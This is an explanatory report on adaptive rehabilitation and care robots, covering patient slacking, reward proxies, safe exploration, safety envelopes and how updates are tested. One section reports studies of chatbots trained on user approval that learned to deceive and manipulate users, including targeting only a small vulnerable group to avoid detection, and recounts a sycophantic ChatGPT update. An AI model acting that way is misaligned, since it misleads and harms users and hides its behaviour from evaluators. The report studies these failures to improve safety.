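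*Optimizing Compliant, Model-Based Robotic Assistance to Promote Neurorehabilitation* (Wolbrecht, Chan and colleagues, 2008) measured slacking in 11 people with long-term arm weakness after a stroke. Each person wore Pneu-WREX, an air-powered frame that supports the arm, and followed a cursor back and forth between two targets 30 centimetres apart. The engineers made the frame soft so that patients could make errors and learn from them. But lifting a relaxed arm took about 40 newtons, and a frame this soft would have let the arm hang about 37 centimetres too low.

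The software therefore learned how much extra force each patient needed. It stored this as 360 numbers for a grid of points in front of the patient, and adjusted the numbers for nearby points whenever the hand strayed from the cursor.

With this standard method, the robot gradually increased its support until it carried nearly 100% of the arm's weight, even when patients tried to move from the start. This happened with both mildly and severely impaired patients. The method rewards the robot for keeping the error small, which it can do by carrying the whole arm.

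### A worked example

Suppose a movement needs 1 unit of effort. The patient supplies p and the robot supplies r, so the error is e = 1 − p − r. After each session, both adjust:

- The patient's effort p becomes 0.9p + 0.3e.
- The robot's help r becomes f × r + 0.3e.

The patient and the robot both do more when there is an error. The 0.9 means that a tenth of the patient's effort fades from one session to the next if there is no error to correct. The robot's *forgetting factor*, f, is the share of its help that it keeps, so with f = 1 it keeps all of it.

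If the patient's effort (p) and the robot's (r) both start at zero and f is 1, the patient's effort rises to 0.41 after three sessions, but drops to 0.31 after ten and 0.19 after 20. Eventually the robot does all the work (p = 0, r = 1). The error is 0.12 after three sessions, 0.06 after ten and 0.03 after 20, so an engineer who watched only the error would see steady improvement throughout.

Each time the patient's effort fades, a small error appears, and the patient and the robot each correct part of it. The patient's added effort then fades again, while the robot's added help stays. The robot would reduce its help only if the arm overshot, which never happens here. It therefore has to reduce its help without being prompted by an error, and a forgetting factor below 1 makes it do so. The table shows where the patient's effort and the robot's help eventually settle.

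| Robot's forgetting factor | Patient's effort | Robot's help | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (keeps everything) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| 0.8 | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| No robot | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 |

The patient does more than the robot only if the robot's help fades faster than the patient's effort, so f has to be below 0.9. The movement is then less accurate, falling 18% short when f is 0.8. An engineer can't use the error to choose a row, because the error is always smallest when the robot does everything.

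### The forgetting term in practice

Wolbrecht's team added a similar term to Pneu-WREX. In simplified form, the learned force F changes at the rate −F/τ plus a correction for the current error, where τ is ten seconds. With no error to correct, the force would fall by about 63% in ten seconds. The team asked volunteers to stay passive and increased the decay rate until the robot could no longer bring the arm to the target, then chose a rate at which it still could.

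With the forgetting term, the robot gave less support to patients with milder impairments. Average errors grew but stayed under 2 centimetres. In a separate test with seven widely spaced targets, all 11 patients could reach every target with the robot's help.

*Human-robot cooperative movement training* (Emken, Benitez and Reinkensmeyer, 2007) calculated how fast a robot should forget. The best controller minimises ½ × error² + ½ × λ × force², where λ sets how heavily the robot's help is penalised. The paper's model of human learning is like the worked example, and in earlier experiments people had kept an average of 0.76 of their muscle force from one step to the next. The best forgetting factor for the robot is then 0.76/(λK² + 1), where K is the stiffness of the leg. With λ at 0.1 and K at 3 newtons per centimetre, it is 0.4. Whenever λ is above zero, the denominator is greater than 1,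 so the robot should forget faster than the person.

Researchers tested this on ten healthy people walking on a treadmill. A robot pushed each person's left leg upwards at every step to imitate an impairment, and could also cancel part of its own push as "help". The help shrank as people learned to resist the push, but it never reached zero, partly because the software treated the normal variation between steps as error. When the researchers made the software ignore variation within each person's usual range, the help faded to zero for everyone.

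Four of the ten also walked with a robot that forgot too slowly, with a factor of 0.9. It ended up cancelling 62%, 88%, 99% and 117% of the push. The researchers then switched everything off without warning. People who have learned to resist an upward push briefly step too low when it disappears, but these four did this much less than after practising without help. They had learned little because the robot had cancelled most or all of the push for them.

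Even a robot that forgets at the right speed may slow learning, because people learn from their errors and the robot makes those errors smaller. Emken and colleagues suggest that robots could instead enlarge errors where large errors are safe. That may be reasonable when a patient is reaching towards a screen, but not when the patient could fall.

### Does slacking hold back recovery?

These experiments show that a robot's help can reduce effort, but they didn't measure recovery. *Real-Time Computer Modeling of Weakness Following Stroke Optimizes Robotic Assistance* (Wolbrecht, Chan and Le, 2007) had earlier described a small pilot in which a woman who'd had a stroke 11 years before trained with the forgetting controller for three hours a week over eight weeks. Her score on the Fugl-Meyer test, which rates arm movement from 0 to 66, rose from 27 to 30. Wolbrecht's team planned to compare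 the controller with and without forgetting in 30 patients. The Pneu-WREX trial published in 2012 instead compared the robot with conventional table-top exercises, so it can't show how much the forgetting term contributed.

Studies of walking provide better evidence. *Technologies and combination therapies for enhancing movement training* describes a trial in which 48 people with long-term effects of stroke practised on a treadmill with help from either a therapist or the Lokomat, a robot that moves the legs. The robot group's walking speed improved about half as much as the therapist group's. The Lokomat guided the legs rigidly and gave patients no feedback about their own contribution, so slacking is a plausible cause. In another study, cited by Wolbrecht and colleagues, people with spinal cord injuries used 60% less energy when a stiff robot helped them walk than when therapists did. But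 the Lokomat also made patients' steps more alike, and learning may need variety, so the trial doesn't prove that slacking was the cause.

Reinkensmeyer knows of only two trials in which robot therapy did significantly worse than the alternative. One used an early Lokomat with nothing to prevent slacking, and the other used a robot that moved patients' wrists while the patients stayed passive. Both results fit the theory, but two trials are not many.

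Slacking also doesn't always appear. *Performance-based robotic assistance during rhythmic arm exercises* reports on two patients whose robot adjusted its help to their performance. If they had been slacking, the help would have grown over the five trials, but it did not. Five trials may have been too few to reveal slacking, since the patient's effort in the worked example rises at first.

Withdrawing help is also risky because patients may give up. *A structural causal model for robot-assisted upper-limb neurorehabilitation* (Balasubramanian, 2026) cites evidence that people are more motivated with a robot's help than without it, even when they succeed equally often. Patients get bored when exercises are too easy and frustrated when they are too hard, so maximum effort is a poor goal for the robot too.

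The same paper cites a combined analysis of 90 randomised trials with about 2,500 people, in which robot therapy for the arm added about 2 points on the Fugl-Meyer scale. The gain did not carry over to abilities such as lifting and carrying objects. Even a respected clinical score is partly a proxy, so a robot that maximised it might still leave a patient unable to use the arm at home.

Newer controllers try to measure effort directly. Kim, Moon and Choi (2026), in *Model Predictive Control-Based Assist-as-Needed Strategy*, point out that a robot that adjusts its help only in response to error will make up for a drop in the user's effort and so hide it. Their controller also measures how hard the user pushes in the direction of the movement, and weights that push separately from the robot's help.

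They tested it by cutting the user's contribution to 45% and giving three controllers the same artificial input. By their measure, the human share was 0.28 with the new controller, 0.60 with an error-based controller and 0.54 with one with a forgetting factor. They interpret the lower figure as a sign that the new controller registered the drop instead of masking it. Noticing that a patient has stopped trying is useful, but the test did not examine whether patients then try harder or recover better.

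### Robots that learn from approval

A companion robot has no tracking error to reduce, so its maker might reward smiles, long conversations or good ratings. Researchers already judge their robots largely this way. Qiu and colleagues found that even the few studies that went beyond users' opinions mostly measured short-term results, such as how well people did a task or whether they took part. A robot trained on such measures would learn to be liked and used, which may or may not help its owner.

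In 2024, Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained chatbots by reinforcement learning on approval from simulated users. The chatbots learned to manipulate and deceive. One told a user recovering from methamphetamine addiction to take a small dose to get through the week. Others told users that a booking had succeeded when it had failed.

In one version of the experiment, only 2% of the simulated users were open to manipulation. The model learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. If a care robot learned to do the same, its maker could test it on hundreds of healthy volunteers and see nothing wrong. Safety training, or a second model to filter out bad answers, helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

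These users were simulated, and the models were small by today's standards, but real people also reward flattery. In 2025, Myra Cheng and colleagues ran two experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. A flattering chatbot left people more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, but they rated its answers as better and were more willing to use it again. A system trained on those ratings would have learned to flatter more.

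OpenAI had already made this mistake with ChatGPT, which had hundreds of millions of users. On 25 April 2025, it updated GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT then used. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

OpenAI later explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the standard tests looked good, users in a small trial seemed to like the model, and OpenAI had no pre-release test specifically for flattery. Users' approval had therefore influenced both the training and the decision to release the update.

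OpenAI could withdraw the update for everybody at once. A companion robot that learned continually from one person might drift towards flattery without anyone else noticing. This could happen even if its weights didn't change. The software agent described earlier, which offered comfort to a user who had been shot, was following records in which reassurance had earned good feedback. No experiment described here shows a physical robot learning to flatter or manipulate a patient, so for care robots this remains a prediction based on chatbots.

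### When a patient can't correct the robot

*Somebody That I Used to Know* (Kubota, Pourebadi and colleagues, 2021) examines robots that adapt to people with dementia. Most methods for learning a person's preferences assume that those preferences stay the same. But many people with dementia become more confused and agitated late in the day, and their abilities change as the disease progresses. A robot that learned in the morning that someone enjoys loud music could cause distress by playing it in the evening.

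Feedback from people with dementia is also harder to interpret. Kubota and colleagues report that face-analysis software works fairly well on other older adults but is much less accurate for people with dementia. A robot that used smiles as feedback might therefore learn partly from its own misreadings. The person may be unable to say that something is wrong, or may not connect a problem with the robot. Family carers could check, but monitoring an adaptive robot would add to the work of people who are often already overburdened.

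One carer told the researchers about a woman with dementia, diabetes and cancer who wanted more than ten popsicles a day. They made her happy but upset her stomach and affected her blood sugar. A robot rewarded for her pleasure would keep bringing them, because she would smile immediately, before the harm appeared. Some carers suggested that a robot could "be the bad guy" and refuse.

A robot could also be too good a companion. Kubota and colleagues worry that if a robot learns all of a person's likes and dislikes, the person might come to prefer it to other people and suffer when it is taken away. Rewarding the robot for time spent with the person would therefore be dangerous, because that time increases when the robot is good company but also when the person has stopped seeing friends.

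### Why feedback is still worth having

Robots should still take into account what patients say. The arm robot can measure force and position, but only the patient knows whether a movement hurts. A robot that learned only from recovery scores could push people through pain, or drill them in movements they don't care about. OpenAI noted that a thumbs-down usually means something has gone wrong.

The same applies to people with dementia. Kubota and colleagues argue that taking part in daily decisions helps them keep their dignity and identity. They discuss a proposal to let robots step in when someone is in danger, for example when climbing on an unsteady chair. Those who proposed this also warned that restraint could lead towards "authoritarian robotics". Giving the person full control isn't safe either, since their judgement may be impaired. As a compromise, the robot could explain, warn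 or suggest something else the person likes. This still limits their freedom, and they may not be able to consent to it.

Patient feedback is probably safest when it limits what the robot can do, and most dangerous when the robot is trained to maximise it. If a patient says that a movement hurts, the arm robot should stop at once and tell the therapist. But if every complaint also lowered its reward, the robot could increase its reward by making the exercises easy, and the patient would slack again. Praise needs even more caution, because a robot can get it without doing anything useful. The maker could record praise to find out whether people like the robot, but leave it out of the training.

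### Choosing a better goal

The simplest improvement is to measure what patients can do without help. In the worked example, the robot that forgets nothing has an error of 0.03 after 20 sessions, but with the robot off, the patient supplies only 0.19 of the effort needed. With a forgetting factor of 0.8, the patient supplies 0.54. Emken and colleagues did this kind of test by switching off their treadmill robot without warning, and the woman in the Pneu-WREX pilot had to move as fast as she could without the robot's help. A clinic could start each session with a few unaided reaches, if the patient can attempt them safely. The robot can't improve the score on those reaches by carrying the arm, though it might still learn to train the tested movement and neglect others.

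Waiting for the real outcome would be better in principle, but it gives the robot very little to learn from. If each patient attends 24 sessions, the arm robot's 5,000 sessions a year produce about 208 final results. If patients' gains typically vary by 5 Fugl-Meyer points around the average, reliably detecting a 2-point difference between two policies would take about 100 patients for each, which together is nearly everyone the clinic treats in a year. Delayed outcomes are therefore more useful for checking a finished version, or for testing whether a proxy predicts recovery, than for adjusting the robot after each session.

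Reinkensmeyer would like a faster measure of recovery. Software can tune an exoskeleton to save energy because energy use can be measured within minutes, but rehabilitation has no equally fast measure of recovery. He proposes a sensor that would detect early signs of lasting, beneficial change in the brain, though he calls this a "moonshot". The sensor's signal would also be another proxy, and researchers would have to check that it still predicted recovery after robots began optimising it.

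Until then, clinicians can set goals that the robot isn't allowed to trade away. A therapist might require the patient to do at least half the work. In the worked example, that means using a forgetting factor of 0.85 or lower and accepting an error of at least 0.17. The doctor and family of the woman who wanted popsicles could agree on a daily limit, and the robot could learn which alternatives she enjoys.

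This approach lets someone who can examine the patient choose how to balance effort, accuracy and comfort. But it takes time, and Kubota and colleagues warn that clinicians and carers may lack both the time and the technical knowledge to teach a robot. A therapist can probably adjust two or three settings described in familiar terms, such as the patient's share of the lifting, but not the weights of a reward function. The settings would also need regular review, because doing half the lifting may be too much for a patient in the first week but too little by the eighth.

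## What risks do patients bear while the robot tries things out?

A robot that trains on existing records learns from choices that a therapist, or an earlier version of the robot, has already made. The training itself exposes nobody to anything new. But as in the overhead-reach example, the records contain no results for choices the robot never made, so it has to try them on a patient. Engineers use the term *exploration* for trying actions with uncertain results in order to learn from them. The patient bears the risk, while much of the benefit may go to later patients.

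### How small risks add up

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the arm robot takes 400 actions in a session, 5% of them exploratory, and that each exploratory action has a 1-in-1,000 chance of hurting the patient. With 20 exploratory actions per session, the chance that at least one does harm is 1 − 0.999²⁰, or about 2%. Over 24 sessions, it rises to about 38%. A clinic with 5,000 sessions a year would expect about 100 harmful actions.

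To cut this to one harmful session in 10,000, the maker would have to reduce the risk of each exploratory action to 1 in 200,000. The maker could hardly confirm this from experience alone, because ruling out a higher rate with 95% confidence takes about 600,000 harmless exploratory actions, or six years of sessions at this clinic. The maker therefore has to limit the danger in advance.

Rehabilitation robots already hurt some patients in ordinary use. *Safety Assessment of Rehabilitation Robots* (Bessler, Prange-Lasonder and colleagues, 2021) reports about 17 adverse events for every 100 people who trained in stationary walking robots. Most affected the skin, muscles or joints, and one was a broken shin bone.

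### Safer ways to explore

Developers can train a robot in simulation first, so that its early mistakes hurt nobody. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring Interaction Safety in Multitask Exoskeleton Control*, trained an exoskeleton controller in simulation for nine kinds of movement. To keep the person and machine stable together, they also used a mathematical condition to limit how the controller's stiffness could vary. *Adaptive Torque Control of Exoskeletons under Spasticity Conditions via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) simulated a knee with spasticity, in which the muscles tighten against movement. The controller learned to stop short of its target when reaching it would have taken too much force.

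Simulation protects the patient only if the simulated body reacts like the real one. A simulation has no patient to report pain, and its muscles tighten according to a formula, whereas a real spasm may start because the patient is cold or frightened.

Another approach is to start from a setting the therapist knows is safe and move outwards in small steps. For example, a patient rates discomfort from 0 to 10, and the therapist sets a limit of 5. The software assumes that discomfort rises by at most 1 point for each 0.1 increase in the assistance setting k. If the patient reports 2 when k is 2.0, any setting up to 2.3 should be acceptable. The robot then tries 2.3, and when the patient reports 3, the safe range extends to 2.5.

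*Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2018) describes a more advanced version, which researchers used on patients with tetraplegia (paralysis of the arms and legs). The software searched for electrical spinal cord stimulation settings that would improve grip. Bad settings are often painful. After 300 to 400 trials, the physicians were confident that the software had found the whole safe region, but few patients could tolerate that many trials of a tiring movement. *Embodied Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance* (2026) reports that fatigue from repeated tuning already limits its use with patients.

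The small-step method assumes that similar settings have similar effects, but a muscle prone to spasm may tolerate a setting of 2.3 and go into spasm at 2.4, raising discomfort from 3 to 8. The safe range can also shrink during a session. Bessler and colleagues cite evidence that steady pressure becomes painful within minutes even at half the level where pain normally starts.

If there are too many settings to explore step by step, software can predict the risk of each and try only those it rates as safe. *Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems* (2024) applied such a method to spinal stimulation through 16 electrical contacts. In a computer model of the nerves and muscles, the method chose safe settings more often than the rival methods did.

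These predictions depend on accurate reports of harm. A patient with reduced sensation may not feel a cuff damaging the skin, and the software then records the harmful setting as safe. Even with accurate predictions, the risk can be too high because small risks add up over a session. A rule that permits any action with a risk below 1 in 1,000 would allow the 2% risk per session calculated above.

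The robot could also ask a person to approve unfamiliar actions. This works for a new exercise, which a therapist can consider in advance, but not for forces that change many times a second. If the robot tried 20 unfamiliar actions in each of 20 daily sessions, the therapist would face 400 requests a day.

Supervisors who watch and step in also make mistakes. In an experiment reported in *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot as it learned three tasks. They tended to intervene when the robot stopped making progress. Their action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections, depending on the task and person. The tasks involved no patient, but the result suggests that a robot moving smoothly towards an injury may not look as if it needs help.

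### A frozen layer between the policy and the motor

Because each of these methods can fail, the maker also needs a *safety envelope*, a set of limits on force, speed, position or dose that learning cannot change. Separate software checks every command from the policy against these limits before the command reaches the motor.

Suppose the arm robot's envelope caps the force at 30 newtons and lets it change by at most 2 newtons every hundredth of a second. The motor is supplying 10 newtons when the policy, after a bad update, commands 45. The envelope raises the force to 12 instead, then 14, and stops at 30 after a tenth of a second. It applies the same limits whatever caused the command. Engineers can test these limits once, and the results still apply after a thousand policy changes, provided the envelope and the hardware stay the same.

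However, the override can mislead the policy. If the robot records 45 newtons when it used 30, it learns to associate the result with the wrong force. In *SAGE*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) address this by including an approximate version of the safety filter in training, while the exact filter still controls what the robot does. At a minimum, the robot should log both the command its policy requested and the one that reached the motor.

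A limit on the motor's force doesn't always limit the force on the patient. If a muscle goes into spasm while a stiff, heavily geared robot is holding the arm, the force on the arm can rise without any new command. *Overview of the role of robots in upper limb disabilities rehabilitation* recommends that the robot stop automatically during a spasm. But a robot that stops by locking its joints may hold the arm against the contracting muscle, so the maker also has to decide when the robot should let the arm move.

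### Slowing down before the limit

A simple cap acts only when the robot reaches it, which may be too late to stop a moving arm. A *control barrier function* makes the robot slow down as it approaches. Engineers define a number, h, that measures how far the robot is from the limit. It is positive on the safe side and negative beyond it. At each step, the software permits only commands that satisfy

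h(next) ≥ (1 − γ) × h(now),

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how quickly the robot may use up its remaining room.

If a patient's elbow must not bend past 120 degrees and is now at 100, h is 20. With γ at 0.1, h must be at least 18 after the next step, so the elbow may bend up to 2 degrees further. At 118 degrees, it may bend only 0.2 degrees further. The permitted step keeps shrinking as the elbow nears 120 degrees, so the elbow never passes that limit. When the policy outputs a larger movement, the software usually substitutes the closest permitted command.

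The same method can limit force. *Guarding Force* (2024) does this by defining h as the maximum force minus the measured force. In *Barrier functions enable safety-conscious force-feedback control* (2022), Dawson, Garrett and colleagues build a controller directly from the maximum forces a user specifies. They point out that robots have difficulty telling "just enough" force from "too much".

The formula guarantees safety only if the software predicts the next value of h well enough. *Active Constraints for Simultaneous Guidance and Safety in Handheld Micromanipulation* (Ho, MacLachlan and Riviere, 2026) adds a safety margin, and its guarantee holds as long as the prediction error stays within that margin. A sudden spasm could cause a larger error. The paper's software also relaxes the safety limit if obeying it would require a movement that the mechanism can't make. *Can I join you?* (2026),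 which uses barrier functions to keep robots from colliding, calls its filter a safety intervention instead of a guarantee, partly because it treats another robot's position as fixed between updates, although the robot, like a patient's arm, can move in that time.

### Where should the limit be?

The best-known force limits come from industry. ISO, the international standards body, published the current edition of ISO 10218-2, its standard for industrial robot installations, in February 2025. According to The Robot Report, the revision of ISO 10218 absorbed an earlier specification for robots that work beside people, which included force and pressure limits for many parts of the body. But the standard does not cover medical uses, healthcare or prosthetics (ISO, 2025).

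Robots that treat impaired movement have their own standard, IEC 80601-2-78, published by IEC, the international body for electrical standards. The current edition, 1.1, came out in March 2024 and covers mechanical hazards, ways of stopping the robot and controllers that respond to the patient's body (IEC, 2024). A draft revision would define these robots partly by their having some autonomy, and it refers makers of feeding robots to ISO 13482, the standard for personal care robots (IEC, 2026). The current edition of ISO 13482 dates from 2014, and its replacement was still awaiting approval in June 2026. Makers therefore have to establish which standard covers their robot before looking for limits.

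Bessler and colleagues explain that a maker can't copy the industrial figures because they describe brief, accidental contact with healthy adults, whereas a rehabilitation robot presses on a patient repeatedly or for a long time. Pressure around a limb starts to hurt at 16 to 34 kilopascals in healthy people, but at about 10 to 18 in people with chronic pain. A limit of 20 would be painless for many healthy people but too high for typical patients with chronic pain.

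A robot that stays within a force limit can still put dangerous pressure on a small area of skin. Thirty newtons spread evenly over 30 square centimetres produce 10 kilopascals, but the same force over 10 square centimetres produces 30 kilopascals. Bessler and colleagues note that pressure peaks over bones and probably at the edges of cuffs, and that sideways rubbing may do more damage than pressure. *Quantification of Comfort for the Development of Binding Parts* cites a study in which at least five of ten people with spinal cord injuries developed skin abnormalities while using a wearable robot. For fragile skin, the maker needs to limit pressure, rubbing and time as well as total force.

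Makers can test some of these dangers without a patient. In *Standardized Testing and Quantitative Safety Assessment for Upper Limb Rehabilitation Robots*, Jiang, Du and colleagues (2026) built an artificial arm that can imitate a spastic shoulder and elbow. When they used it to test a rehabilitation robot, they found weaknesses in the robot's fault detection and structural safety.

### Do the limits work?

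Ho and colleagues counted violations with and without a barrier function. Four novices used a handheld robot to hold a needle tip on a target for five and a half minutes, and the researchers analysed the last five minutes. The needle passed through a small hole that represented the opening through which a surgeon enters the eye. Touching the edge of the hole counted as a violation.

| Help from the robot | Time touching the edge | Longest contact | Typical tip error |
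|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 95 seconds | 0.36 mm |
| Tremor reduction | 72.0% | 217 seconds | 0.47 mm |
| Safety limit | 0.2% | 0.9 seconds | 1.11 mm |
| Safety limit and guidance to the target | 0.3% | 0.4 seconds | 0.38 mm |

The limit almost eliminated violations, but on its own it tripled the tip error, because the robot protected the edge of the hole by moving the tip off target. Adding guidance restored accuracy. Tremor reduction, which took no account of the hole, made violations more common. The robot did not learn and there was no patient, so the experiment supports using a limit but doesn't show how well one would restrain a robot that is exploring.

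*Neurotremor* (Aueawattthanaphisut, Srichaisak and Ieochai, 2025) describes a wearable arm device that is closer to a learning healthcare robot. After each trial, the device adjusts its level of help and the difficulty of a game, within fixed limits on joint angle and motor force. Twelve healthy volunteers used it without any device-related injury, and staff never had to press the emergency stop. But nobody used the device without the limits, so the study can't show that the limits prevented any harm. Twelve people are also too few to rule out a high injury rate.

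*CarryOn* (2026) tested robots controlled by large neural networks in simulation. The original policy broke a safety rule in 71.1% of attempts, and a policy trained on 19,664 safe demonstrations still did so in 52.6%. Adding a separate safety filter to the original policy cut its violation rate to 22.7%, but the share of attempts that succeeded without a violation rose only from 6.7% to 14.6%. The filter prevented many unsafe contacts, but it could not make a poor policy competent, and it still allowed far too many violations for use near a patient.

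### Harm within every limit

An envelope can't detect an action that is within every limit but wrong for the particular patient. The arm robot might give 5 newtons of help to someone who needs 20, and the patient might strain a shoulder or give up. If a robot supports a person's weight, too little force could cause a fall. A minimum force would help there, but an ankle exoskeleton could still trip its wearer by pushing with a permitted force at the wrong moment.

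A robot's speech is even harder to limit than its movement. A companion robot might prompt a dizzy person to stand up or advise someone to skip a medicine, and limits on force and speed would prevent neither mistake. *Human Factor Engineering Research for Rehabilitation Robots* found that most safety research concentrates on the robot's own control system, and that too little assesses whether the rehabilitation training suits the patient's condition.

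### The case for modular guardrails

Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026), a different team from the developers of SRT-H, propose a broader form of protection in *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*. They focus on robots that use foundation models, the large general-purpose networks behind chatbots and vision-language-action policies. Such a robot can make a physically unsafe movement, choose an inappropriate task or behave in a way people find unpredictable, and they argue that no single mechanism can prevent all three.

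Their design monitors the robot's perception, plans and commands, and can block an action at two points. A *decision gate* checks the plan before the robot starts, and can reject it or ask the user for clarification. An *action gate* checks each movement, as a safety envelope does. Neither gate should share parameters or training goals with the policy, and no command should be able to bypass them. This separation also protects the gates as the robot keeps learning, because an update that damages the policy leaves them intact.

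One alternative is to train the model to be safe. Kim and colleagues accept that this improves typical behaviour, but point out that nothing then stops the robot when the model fails in a new situation. The *CarryOn* simulation supports this point. Kim and colleagues also reject relying on physical limits alone, because a collision filter can't detect that handing somebody a knife may be dangerous. They reject relying on a plan checker alone because it can't react to a sudden disturbance.

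Separate gates can make a robot too cautious. In one example, a robot is carrying a hot pan when a child walks towards its path. A decision gate with a fixed rule might freeze the robot while it is still holding the pan. The proposed solution is to let the two gates work together, so that the robot keeps a metre from the child instead of the usual 30 centimetres, slows down and puts the pan somewhere farther away.

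Kim and colleagues acknowledge two other problems. If the decision gate also uses a foundation model, it may have learned from much the same data as the policy and make the same mistakes. Large models can also be slow, so the action gate may have to restrain the robot while the decision gate is still working. Kim and colleagues support their case with argument and invented scenarios, but no experiment comparing their full design with simpler ones. This evidence is too weak to justify the word "necessary", although the case for an independent limit on movement is convincing.

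The guardrails may also need to change. Kim and colleagues want developers to be able to update them separately, and Ho and colleagues plan to adjust their safety margin to the user and to fatigue. If that adjustment is automatic, some of the safety limits will also change as the robot learns. It would be safer to let a therapist tighten the limits for a patient at any time, but require a test before anyone loosens them beyond the manufacturer's approved range.

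The arm robot could have a useful decision gate without a second large model if its software rejected any exercise that isn't on the therapist's approved list for that patient. This check would be instant and wouldn't share the policy's blind spots, but it would depend on the therapist keeping the list up to date. No such list could cover everything a companion robot might say.

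## How can an update be tested before patients meet it?

A safety envelope can't stop every bad update, so the maker also has to test each new version before release. Testing reveals common faults quickly, but ruling out rare injuries takes more sessions than most versions will ever have.

### How many harmless sessions are enough?

If a version injures someone in a fraction p of its sessions, the chance of n sessions without an injury is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually rule out a value of p when this chance is below 5%, which happens once p exceeds about 3/n. After 300 injury-free sessions, the risk could still be 1 in 100. Showing that the arm robot's risk is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 injury-free sessions, or six years at 5,000 a year. If one injury occurs, the total needed rises to about 47,000 sessions.

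If the maker replaces the version every night, each version gets only 20 sessions. Twenty harmless sessions rule out only risks above about 14%, and a version that hurt one patient in ten would have a 12% chance of hurting no one that day. A fleet in 100 clinics would reach 30,000 sessions in 15 working days, but those sessions would all be with patients, which a test before release is meant to avoid.

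The 3/n rule also assumes that every session carries the same risk, independently of the others. That would be false if the danger came from an unusual shoulder and a patient who had one was almost certain to be hurt at some point. The number of patients would then matter more than the number of sessions. If each patient attends 24 sessions, 30,000 sessions involve only 1,250 patients, and finding no injuries among them rules out only risks above about 1 in 400 patients.

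Average scores can hide harm of this kind. *Beyond P-Values* (Chakraborty, 2026) proposes borrowing a measure from finance, the average loss in the worst 5% of cases. For example, one version of the arm robot might cause discomfort of 2 out of 10 in every session, while another causes 1.5 in 95 sessions out of 100 and 9 in the other five. The second version has the lower average discomfort, about 1.9, but its worst 5% of sessions average 9. A maker could include this measure in any of the tests below.

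### When the old version's record counts for the new one

Makers would need far fewer sessions if they could count the old version's record as evidence for the new one. According to *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, by Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, engineers have long used older systems' failure histories this way, but typically for hardware, and doing so is harder for software.

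In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) calculated how far a self-driving car must travel without a death to show that it is as safe as a human driver. Without any prior belief about the car's safety, the distance is about 275 million miles. Somebody who is already 90% sure that the car is 100 times safer than a human driver needs only 69 million miles, but somebody who is 10% sure needs 476 million, because the method always assumes the worst case that fits the person's stated beliefs.

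Such confidence could come from a simple safety system that uses no machine learning and that engineers can verify by conventional methods. The arm robot's safety envelope is one such system. However, a new policy may fail in new ways, and the envelope may catch those failures less reliably than it caught the old ones.

The table shows how much more evidence a new version needs after the old one has been approved. The last column applies the same formula to the arm robot, using invented figures. The target is 1 injury in 10,000 sessions, the assessor was 90% sure beforehand that the old version's risk was at most 1 in a million, and the old version has completed 7,500 sessions without an injury.

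| How sure is the assessor that the new version is no worse? | Extra miles for the car | Extra sessions for the arm robot |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | None | None |
| 99% | 19 million | 2,100 |
| 80% | 170 million | 19,000 |

An assessor who is 80% sure that the new version is no worse than the old one needs more evidence for the new version than the old one needed by itself. The 90% confidence applied only to the old version, so the assessor starts with a much weaker belief about the new one.

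Doubts also add up over a series of updates. If the maker is 99% sure that each nightly update did no harm, and the doubts are independent, then after 250 updates it is only 8% sure that none of them did harm.

### Passing because the test was too small

Because rare injuries are hard to measure, makers mostly compare versions on frequent tasks, such as detecting the start of a spasm. They then choose a *non-inferiority margin*, the largest loss of performance that still counts as "no worse" in the test.

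The risk of releasing a bad update depends heavily on whether the data must prove that the update is acceptable or that it is harmful. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (2026) gives an example in which a new model is 20 points worse than the old one, the largest acceptable loss is 5 points, and the test is small enough to have a typical error of 10 points. If the maker blocks the update only when the data prove that the loss is too large, it will release this model 56% of the time. If it releases the update only when the data prove that any loss is acceptable, it will release this model about once in 1,200 attempts.

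If a maker only has to show that a test did not prove harm, it benefits from testing fewer patients, because a smaller test is less likely to detect harm. A hospital that reads "we found no significant decline" in a release note should therefore ask how large a decline the test could have missed.

### Small losses that add up

A series of updates can do damage even if each one passes a properly designed test. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) studied this problem, called *bio-creep*, in simulations of diagnostic software. The term comes from drug trials, in which each new drug may be slightly worse than the one it is compared with.

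They call an update *acceptable* if it is better on at least one measure and worse by no more than the margin on any other. In symbols, with m for a measure and ε for the margin, m(new) > m(old) on at least one measure and m(new) ≥ m(old) − ε on all of them. Their two measures are *sensitivity*, the share of real cases that the software detects, and *specificity*, the share of healthy people it clears. For the arm robot, these could be the share of spasms it detects and the share of normal movements it leaves uninterrupted.

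In their deterioration scenario, the margin is 0.05. Each update loses 0.025 on one measure and gains 0.0125 on the other, and the two measures take turns. If both start at 0.90, they change as follows:

| Updates so far | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9000 | 0.9000 |
| 1 | 0.8750 | 0.9125 |
| 2 | 0.8875 | 0.8875 |
| 3 | 0.8625 | 0.9000 |
| 4 | 0.8750 | 0.8750 |
| 20 | 0.7750 | 0.7750 |

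Each of these updates is acceptable when compared with the version before it, because it loses only half the allowed margin and improves something else. After 20 updates, the robot misses 22.5% of spasms instead of 10%. A maker could cause this without bad intent by switching to a cheaper sensor, then simplifying the model, then dropping an input that clinics find tedious to record.

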